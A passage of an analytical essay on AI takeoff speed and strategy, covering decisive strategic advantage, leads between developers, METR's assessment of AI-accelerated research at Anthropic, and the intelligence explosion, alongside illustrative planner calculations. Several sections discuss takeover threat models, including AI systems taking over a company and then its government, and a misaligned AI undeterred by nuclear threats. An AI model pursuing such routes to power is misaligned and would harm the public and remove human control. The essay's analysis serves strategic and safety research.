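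If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano once expected to come before any one-year doubling. Governments would therefore not get the economic warning that was supposed to alarm them.

This still might not count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's old measure. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but expect advanced economies to grow by about 4–5% a year for the next 10–15 years. At 5%, an economy takes 14 years to double. AI could therefore overthrow a government before output had doubled at either of the speeds Christiano's measure compares. The measure was sensible for someone who expected economic power and dangerous capability to arrive together, but it's much less useful if they arrive separately.

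He may still expect continuous progress, since continuous progress can be very fast. But he told Patel there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth, and that people would probably need to slow it down somehow.

The argument about theft matters most for strategy. The case for going early relied on companies slowing down once they saw danger. Christiano thinks slowing down will have very serious drawbacks if a foreign government can steal the models or the methods and continue development while the companies hold back. Pausing now to improve security is meant to let companies pause later for safety.

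A pause would let China catch up by up to a year if Chinese developers kept going at the same pace. But a lead isn't worth much if China can steal it, so a smaller, secure lead might be worth more. A pause would also create an overhang, because chips would keep accumulating while the algorithms stood still. On the earlier made-up figures, a pause of 6–12 months would shorten a twelve-month takeoff by three to five months. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the pause leaves companies able to slow down during the remaining months, but not if they spend it getting ready to race.

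Christiano's change of strategy fits the grid quite well. He favoured cooperation when there seemed to be more time, and came to favour a pause when the timeline fell to a year or so, without having to conclude that alignment was hopeless. His pause is much narrower than a global moratorium, though, and a few companies could begin it. One person's change of mind can't show that the grid is correct, and the one-in-three figure is a judgement, like everyone else's estimates.

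### Does the intelligence explosion matter?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop, and whether to slow progress to prevent it. He has published and followed both sides, and has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

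His priorities suggest one good reason for the doubt. In Smith and Naam (2026), *AI biosecurity*, he calls AI-assisted biological attack the most pressing issue facing humanity. Natural viruses kill people by accident, but someone could use AI to design one to kill. An AI could help with this without being able to improve itself. A country could suffer an engineered plague while it spent the next five years arguing about takeoff speed. Better air filtering and faster vaccines would be worth having however fast takeoff is.

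People who accept where AI is going but expect it to take longer still need an endgame. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the usual claims about superintelligence each combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone can agree that AI will eventually do most AI research and outperform every expert, and think it will take decades. Slow progress doesn't end competition between states or solve the problem of aligning AI that is cleverer than its makers.

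People who disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is can still agree on much of what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this isn't a huge gap, that the world needs a sensible plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

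But a sensible plan has to include some things and leave out others, and the explosion matters when it changes which. The made-up planner scored a multipolar world at 0.42 and a moratorium at 0.36 in a slow takeoff, and at 0.07 and 0.18 in a fast one. If *q* is the chance of a fast takeoff, the moratorium becomes the better choice when

0.36(1 − *q*) + 0.18*q* > 0.42(1 − *q*) + 0.07*q*,

which happens once *q* is above about 35%. If an explosion before 2029 counts as the fast case and anything else as the slow one, Erdil's 20% favours the multipolar world and Kokotajlo's 50% or more favours the moratorium.

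At a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, the multipolar world is ahead by less than 0.03, and at 50% the moratorium is ahead by about the same amount, so a planner at either figure would expect to lose little by adopting the other's plan. But if a fast takeoff happens, a planner who chose the multipolar world loses 0.11, more than half of what the best choice would have offered.

Smith's objection is therefore strongest for protective work that helps at any speed, much of which is still to be done, and weakest for decisions with a deadline. A hospital can improve its ventilation without knowing whether an intelligence explosion is coming, but a company deciding whether to use next year's computing power to automate its own research has to consider that question.

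## Whether a fast takeoff turns a lead into control

The case for a single controlling power assumes that a fast takeoff lets whoever is slightly ahead take control. That requires the leader's AI to become much better than everyone else's, and the leader to find a way to use it that rivals can't stop. A faster takeoff widens the gap only under certain assumptions about how rivals learn, and even a very wide gap doesn't guarantee control.

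### Months ahead and times better

A lead can be measured in time, as how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level, or in capability, as how much better the leader's AI is today. News reports usually give leads in months, but the outcome of a cyberattack or a war would depend on the difference in capability.

Suppose the rival follows the same path as the leader, *T* months behind, and capability doubles every *D* months. The leader's AI is then

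2^(*T*/*D*)

times as capable. With a six-month lead and capability doubling every year, that comes to 1.4 times. If capability doubles every month, it comes to 64 times. ("Capability" here means something like the amount of useful research that a fixed number of chips can do, since nobody knows what it would mean for intelligence to double.) The rival hasn't slowed down at all. Six months simply contains six doublings instead of half of one.

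The 64-fold advantage lasts only while both projects keep improving. If progress reaches a ceiling, perhaps because nobody can find better algorithms for existing chips, the rival reaches the same ceiling six months later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then.

This arithmetic also assumes that the rival works everything out for itself. Suppose instead that both projects learn from the same published research. The leader knows 100 useful ideas that the rival doesn't, and the field publishes 100 new ones a year, so the rival is twelve months behind. If research speeds up tenfold, the field publishes 1,000 ideas a year. The leader's lead in capability is still 100 ideas, but the rival now needs only about five weeks to gain that many.

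### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found in it

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual takeoff could have a single winner. His evidence was mostly military. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast, that 30-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months, and technology projects sometimes get that far ahead.

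England failed to keep its early industrial technology secret because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to do better, since a company leaks far less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in a takeoff of this kind at 30% or more.

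In one illustration, he overstates the leader's advantage. He imagines it narrowing to six months and equates this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If takeoff is 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Takeoff would have to be about 60 times as fast for six months to match the 30-year lead he had in mind.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. If every project hoards its discoveries, the projects are like two identical cars accelerating up the same ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house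 and gets the other 90% from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader's lead in ideas still grows a little, but it loses most of its lead in time.

A made-up example shows how much the in-house share matters. The leader again starts 100 ideas and twelve months ahead. Research then speeds up tenfold, so the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, while the rival discovers nothing itself and learns only what is public.

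| | All ideas public | 10% in-house | 30% in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after one year | 100 ideas, 1.2 months | 200 ideas, 2.7 months | 400 ideas, 6.9 months |
| Lead after two years | 100 ideas, 1.2 months | 300 ideas, 4 months | 700 ideas, 12 months |

At 30%, the leader's lead is back to twelve months after two years, and it now amounts to seven times as many ideas. This fits Kokotajlo's own caveat that having 30% of the relevant research happen inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. A rival that made its own discoveries would do better than the table suggests.

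A shorter lead in time doesn't necessarily make the leader weaker. If research goes ten times as fast, the lead needed for domination may also shrink to a tenth. Kokotajlo assumed this in 2019. When all ideas are public, a leader that was one year ahead and needed 30 is now five weeks ahead and needs three years, so it still has about a thirtieth of the lead it needs. One reader suggested tying decisive advantage to the number of hoarded ideas instead of calendar time, and Kokotajlo thought there was probably a better model along those lines. Under either model, faster research brings the leader closer to domination only to the extent that the leader keeps its discoveries to itself.

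### When an early lead becomes permanent

For RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asked when an early lead in AGI would turn into lasting economic dominance. The study models two rival blocs, a leader and a follower. Without the initial head start and the limits on hardware, the model reduces to two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bz*

d*z*/d*t* = *cx* − *kz*

Here *x* is the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI, and *z* is the gap in how widely they use it. Both are logarithms, so zero means parity. The follower catches up on use at rate *k*. The strength of a bloc's learning from using AI is *b*, and the strength of the effect of better AI on wider use is *c*.

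The most important number is *a*. If it is positive, good AI helps the leader build better AI faster than knowledge spreads, and the gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. If *a* is negative, copying tends to shrink the gap, but the gap can still widen if learning and wider use reinforce each other strongly enough, which happens when *bc* is greater than |*a*|*k*. For example, if copying closes both gaps at 20% a year, |*a*|*k* is 0.04, so the gap widens if *b* and *c* are each slightly above 0.2.

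A bloc can't use more AI than its chips can run, so a chip shortage holds the leader back at first. But a richer bloc can afford more chips, learn from running them and become richer still, so the shortage may end up protecting the leader.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer by the end. Lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from about 42% to 60%.

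The figure of one half depends more on the chosen ranges than on anything known about AI. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive, making the lead self-reinforcing, in about five runs out of eight. Of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive *a*. The leader therefore became a hundred times richer in nearly 80% of the runs with a self-reinforcing lead and in only about 5% of the others. Sytsma set the top of the range by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would stay out of the follower's reach. That quarter is a guess about the same unknown as the in-house share in Kokotajlo's example.

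Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond. In one set of runs, the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its construction of new capacity. The strongest version of these restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without a self-reinforcing lead, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting much earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Waiting for proof that a rival is pulling away therefore hurts the follower most when the lead is self-reinforcing, which is the case that worries people most.

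The model may make permanent dominance look too easy. The follower catches up at a constant rate however far behind it falls, whereas a real government would presumably try harder as the gap grew. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make runaway gaps rarer and eventually stop them from widening. The model also assumes that AI is reliable and aligned. Even when the lead reinforces itself, a hundredfold gap takes about ten years on average to open, so the model is a poor guide to a takeoff of a few weeks.

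### How far apart developers were in 2026

The leading American companies' models have been very close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. Among models released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. The margins of error overlap, so the true order could easily be different. Judging by the models on sale, no company had a six-month lead that a fast takeoff could multiply.

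Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI put them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later gaps of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September and 6–7 months in cyber capabilities in October.

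The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the cyber gap between open and frontier models narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models it tested in mid-2026 4–7 months behind, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. Public tests also probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on those with public data, but 8–10 months on those with private data.

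Estimates can also go out of date quickly. In May, Amodei put China 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, since his estimate was specifically about cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, by Moonshot's own figures (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

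The same post distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking measures of a gap. AISI's method is backward-looking and measures how long ago the leaders had models as good as the follower's best one today. A planner worried about takeoff needs the forward-looking measure, which is how long the follower will take to match the leader's best model today. Suppose a rival's best model matches the one the leader had six months ago. If the leader then makes a huge advance overnight, the backward-looking gap is still six months, even if the rival now needs two years to catch up. AISI warns that its measured gap can't predict when open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. But two companies made the jump in the same month, which suggests that the leaders are close in more than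 their published scores.

In *Are open models catching up*, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis describe the gap as moving in cycles, in which a leader jumps ahead, for instance with models that reason step by step, and others catch up once they have reverse-engineered the advance. If so, a faster takeoff would help the leader whenever its jumps came faster than others could copy them. For example, if copying takes six months and the leader makes a new jump every two months, it stays about three jumps ahead.

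### Whether copying can keep up

Copying currently works well for the followers, considering how few chips they have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A smaller company can try to make up for this by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training its model on the output of the leaders' models, loosely called distillation. But an idea that helps everyone equally doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in computing power.

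Epoch AI doubts that the smaller companies can out-invent the larger ones, since testing an idea properly often takes a lot of computing power. Reproducing other people's ideas can be quick. A small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But followers still need time to find out what works and then perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders keep working in the meantime. Distillation helps the followers most. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it can make up for having several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

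A fast takeoff would threaten distillation in particular. Nobody can train on the output of a model its owner doesn't sell, and a company whose best model is speeding up its own research has a good reason to keep it in-house. Epoch AI expects AI's help with research to matter much more within a few years. That help could widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stayed the same.

Keeping discoveries secret is expensive, though. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could live on investors' money while it hoarded its discoveries, noting that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company around a billion dollars a year. But frontier companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions each, and one that stopped selling its best models would need very patient investors or government funding.

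### From a better AI to control

Suppose the leader gets 64 times ahead while its rivals still own most of the world's chips. If it has 10% of the chips and uses each one 64 times as productively as its rivals do, it does about 88% of the world's useful AI work, even if everyone else pools their chips. If it uses each one 1.4 times as productively, it does about 14%. Kokotajlo thought a coalition would struggle to share AI research, because so much depends on a few talented people talking face to face. His argument is less convincing if chips matter as much as Epoch AI thinks, since allies can lend each other chips fairly easily.

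Theft would quickly shrink the leader's advantage. If a rival steals the leader's latest methods every three months, the leader can never be more than three months ahead. With capability doubling every month, the leader can then be at most 8 times as capable as the rival, and its share of the world's useful AI work at that point falls from 88% to about 47%. Christiano has warned about how easily intruders got into OpenAI and Anthropic, so a planner can't assume that a lead will stay secret. A thief without enough chips gains less, but a stolen model is easier to use than a stolen bomb design because it doesn't require enriching uranium.

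Physical production is slower than software. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant plan for a drone swarm. Somebody still has to build the factories and train an army to use the drones, making thousands of small decisions along the way. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. AI-run robots might shorten these times a good deal, but a takeoff lasting a few weeks would be over before anyone could finish a new factory or data centre. The leader could then act only through what already existed, such as computer networks, weapons and people it could persuade or pay.

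Nuclear weapons may be the largest obstacle to turning a lead into control. Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To be safe from retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, and thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. A defence would have to deal with decoys, missiles that change course at random, and bombs smuggled in by boat. An overwhelming economy doesn't solve either problem. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

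Fearon's case is good but depends more on time than he allows. He says it doesn't depend critically on how soon superintelligence arrives. But many of the countermeasures he describes would take a long time to put in place, such as isolating command systems more thoroughly from outside networks or hiding weapons where no missile defence could stop them. In a fast takeoff, a country would have to rely on the forces it already had. Fearon also admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

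Deterrence doesn't cover every route to power either. Fearon's argument is about taking territory from a nuclear state. In his review, Kokotajlo was more worried about a company gaining control of its own government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and dirty tricks, probably after AI systems had taken over the company. Nuclear weapons can't prevent that. The threat of losing cities also might not deter a misaligned AI as it would a government, because the AI might not care about cities once it could run its own power stations and chip factories.

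Rivals may feel pressure to attack early even if a bid for control couldn't succeed. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it's true.

The made-up planner in the last section gave a national project's bid for control a 60% chance of succeeding without a war or a coup. Suppose the planner now estimates the obstacles separately, giving the project an 80% chance of keeping its lead secure, a 70% chance of turning it into something usable in time and a 60% chance of getting past nuclear deterrence. Multiplied together, these give about a 34% chance of success. The AI's chance of being aligned must then be about 90%, rather than 50%, for the bid to beat a moratorium.

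### Fast takeoffs with many powers, slow takeoffs with one

A fast takeoff could still leave several powers if the leading projects started it almost together. If capability doubles every month, a two-week lead makes the leader only 1.4 times as capable as its rivals, the same as a six-month lead when capability doubles every year. Several powers could also survive if rivals had plenty of chips and kept learning the leader's methods through theft or legally required publication. A leader far ahead in software might still face nuclear states it couldn't disarm, and its software progress might hit a ceiling before its factories were ready, giving rivals time to reach the same ceiling. All these outcomes require people to stay in control of their AI. If several competing projects each lost control in the same month, the result would not be a multipolar endgame in any useful sense.

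A slow takeoff could still end with one power in control if the leader kept enough of its discoveries to itself for long enough. If it stopped licensing its AI, it would remove one reason Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave for expecting competitors to keep up. Export controls could have a similar effect by leaving one country with most of the chips. In Sytsma's model, a leader that keeps spending its extra income on hardware can pull away even when its technology steadily leaks to the follower, though only about 2% of all runs reached a hundredfold gap this way. The follower has years to respond, and early action usually works, but a gap that widens gradually gives it no obvious moment to act.

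## What the evidence says about how fast takeoff will be

A takeoff lasting weeks or months would have to come mostly from better software on existing chips. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at one leading company. The evidence that this speed-up will keep growing by itself is much weaker.

### The software-only intelligence explosion

A software-only intelligence explosion starts when researchers find a better algorithm that lets the same chips run more or smarter AI workers. If those workers can do AI research, they find the next algorithm sooner. People limit the pace for as long as they do part of the work. Once AI does all of it, the research workforce grows as fast as the software improves.

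The work also gets harder, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Let *E* be all the research effort anyone has ever put into AI software, and let *S* be the software's quality, meaning how much useful research a fixed stock of chips can do with it. A common assumption is that, in suitable units,

*S* = *E*^*r*

so quality doubles *r* times whenever total effort doubles. Once AI does the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to *S*. If *r* is above 1, doubling the total effort more than doubles the rate at which new effort arrives, so the next doubling takes less time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

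Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first doubling of quality takes two months.

| *r* | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 9 years |
| 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | Just over a year |
| 2 | Under 7 months |

Forethought modelled this in 2025, starting from the point at which AI can do all AI research. Its central estimate of *r* was about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both values that produce an explosion and values at which progress fizzles out. The model gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. The inputs are based partly on past improvements in algorithms and partly on judgement.

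Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is roughly

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

On this formula, doubling the AI workforce on the same chips multiplies the pace by only about 1.5. The loop would then keep accelerating only if *r* were above about 1.8, unless the estimate of *r* already included the effect of scarce experiments.

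### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

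The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or because its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

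A near-doubling of the pace can have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar jump of about 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A new training method can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps about 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old rate, the same share means AI adds 24% of the old rate.

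Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its judgement deserves more weight than a company's own account. But there is much better public evidence for the acceleration than for its cause.

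Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change in the pace. The faster trend is much clearer when unreleased internal models are included.

METR's assessment also isn't enough to determine *r*, because the company's chips were multiplying while AI was helping its researchers. Kwa puts the growth in computing power at about threefold a year. A feedback loop that needed a constant supply of new chips could produce the same doubling, then slow down when the supply ran short. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but didn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

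### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring automation directly by tracking how much AI research AI systems do, as well as tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude, Anthropic's own model, led about 26% of the company's measured model-development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people supervise. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it fully autonomously. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of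 detail. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

The rise is striking, but the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. It also relies on Claude to grade Claude, and the 26% of the work could matter much more or much less than its share suggests. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

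### How fast the researchers would have to be

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on chips. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts.

AI capabilities improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so after several months the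 required labour speed-up may be about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Other estimates of the speed-up needed to double the pace are quite different. Greenblatt's formula gives about 3.5x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5x and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x. Anthropic once suggested ten times the speed-up it was then observing, which would have been around 40x.

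These differences matter for forecasting. Under a simple power law, quadrupling the pace takes a 12-fold speed-up if doubling it takes a 3.5-fold speed-up, but a 100-fold speed-up if doubling it takes a 10-fold one. Someone who thinks Anthropic's researchers are already ten times as fast should be impressed by the AI, but should also conclude that making researchers faster increases the pace surprisingly little.

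Code output gives another estimate. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives an overall speed-up of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. This estimate hardly changes if coding can partly substitute for other work or depends heavily on it.

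Kwa's estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and people may ask it for tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 but notes that colleagues disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, a value of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure, though Kwa's data are several months older.

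Self-reports are less reliable. In an early-2025 METR experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice, but the 12-fold figure is still weak evidence by itself.

### Why the acceleration might fade

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise diminishing returns. Cotra accepts that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, which is why the required speed-up keeps rising. With a constant workforce, percentage progress slows at any value of *r*, because each doubling of total effort takes longer. An explosion is still possible if AI enlarges the workforce fast enough to compensate, but nobody has measured whether it does so on a fixed stock of chips.

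Ramez Naam emphasises partial automation and limits on computing power. If AI did a share *p* of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go at most

1/(1 − *p*)

times as fast. At *p* = 26%, the limit is only about 1.35. At 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100. This is a good reason for scepticism while people still do much of the work. But it also implies that the last few per cent matter most, so slow gains during partial automation are compatible with a very fast takeoff near the end.

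Another doubt is whether AI can tell good research from bad. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses the objection that most of the work lies in turning fuzzy goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel replies that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found on one measure also tend to help elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on translation.

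Data could be a limit too. Patel and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. This makes data less of an obstacle to a software-only explosion, though it doesn't show that filtering the same text will keep improving models.

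### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In a discussion Patel published on 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, says the main difference is how likely each thinks a software-only explosion is. He describes this as a feedback loop that continues for many orders of magnitude and might produce ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of it happening in the next three years at 10–20%.

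By that description, Erdil's explosion is more extreme than Forethought's 20% case, in which ten years of progress happen in one year. Forethought also assumes that full automation has already happened. So someone could accept Forethought's numbers and still agree more with Erdil than with Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and today's weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly, including the amount of data AI needs to learn something. His forecast is roughly the chance that full automation comes in time multiplied by the chance that an explosion follows. If those chances are 80% and 65%, the result is 52%. Lowering both to 45% gives 20%. Fairly moderate doubts about both steps are therefore enough to move someone from Kokotajlo's forecast to Erdil's.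 Christiano's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's.

They agree about policy towards China despite these different odds. They also discussed how well future AIs will treat people, and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. How AIs treat people affects the danger of a fast takeoff more than its likelihood.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's subtitle gives the objection: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause needs public support to last, and more people may support one after they have seen what AI can do. Waiting makes particular sense for Erdil because his median date for full automation is 2040, so a pause in 2026 could end long before the dangerous period. It makes much less sense on Kokotajlo's dates, because if full automation comes in 2027, governments that wait for everyone to understand may have only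 months left to act, or none.

Williams makes a more general argument that also supports Erdil's view. He argues for starting from a low probability because changes as large and fast as the predicted ones almost never happen. But he also points out that forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened in July 2025. That is a good reason not to dismiss forecasts of fast progress, though a mathematics contest is poor evidence about a feedback loop that nobody has seen.

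### Fast in the laboratory, slower outside

AI can progress much faster inside a laboratory than it changes the world outside. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. People with this view can accept everything METR found and still expect a slow takeoff in the economy.

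Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a reason for the gap. A cleverer scientist picks better experiments, but a cell culture still takes as long to grow. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, represents intelligence as the chance *β* of picking the best available idea instead of choosing at random. If a fraction *r* of ideas are any good (a different *r* from the one above), the chance of picking a good one is

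*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

An agent with *β* = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1, and only if good ideas are rare. If half the ideas are good, it is about 1.7 times as fast.

Luuk then ran 100 simulations for each combination of setting and intelligence level. An agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, where each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units in a digital one, where each test took one. Requiring permission for some steps in the digital field cut the advantage of a very intelligent agent over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

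These results come from a model, not from measurements of AI or laboratories. The cap of nine follows from the chosen values of *β*, and the model assumes that every test takes a fixed time that intelligence can't shorten. A real AI might design quicker tests, run thousands at once, or replace some with simulation. Luuk also recognises that the argument largely doesn't apply to purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, though a training run that takes weeks is similar to a slow experiment. The paper is therefore better evidence against new weapons or medicines appearing within days than against a software-only intelligence explosion.

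Different endgames depend on the speed of progress in different areas. Progress in the laboratories sets the deadline for a moratorium, and slow change in the economy doesn't extend it. Defensive acceleration fares badly if laboratories move fast but adoption is slow. A bid for sole control needs fast progress in both the laboratory and the military, unless a cyberattack would be enough.

### What would change the forecast

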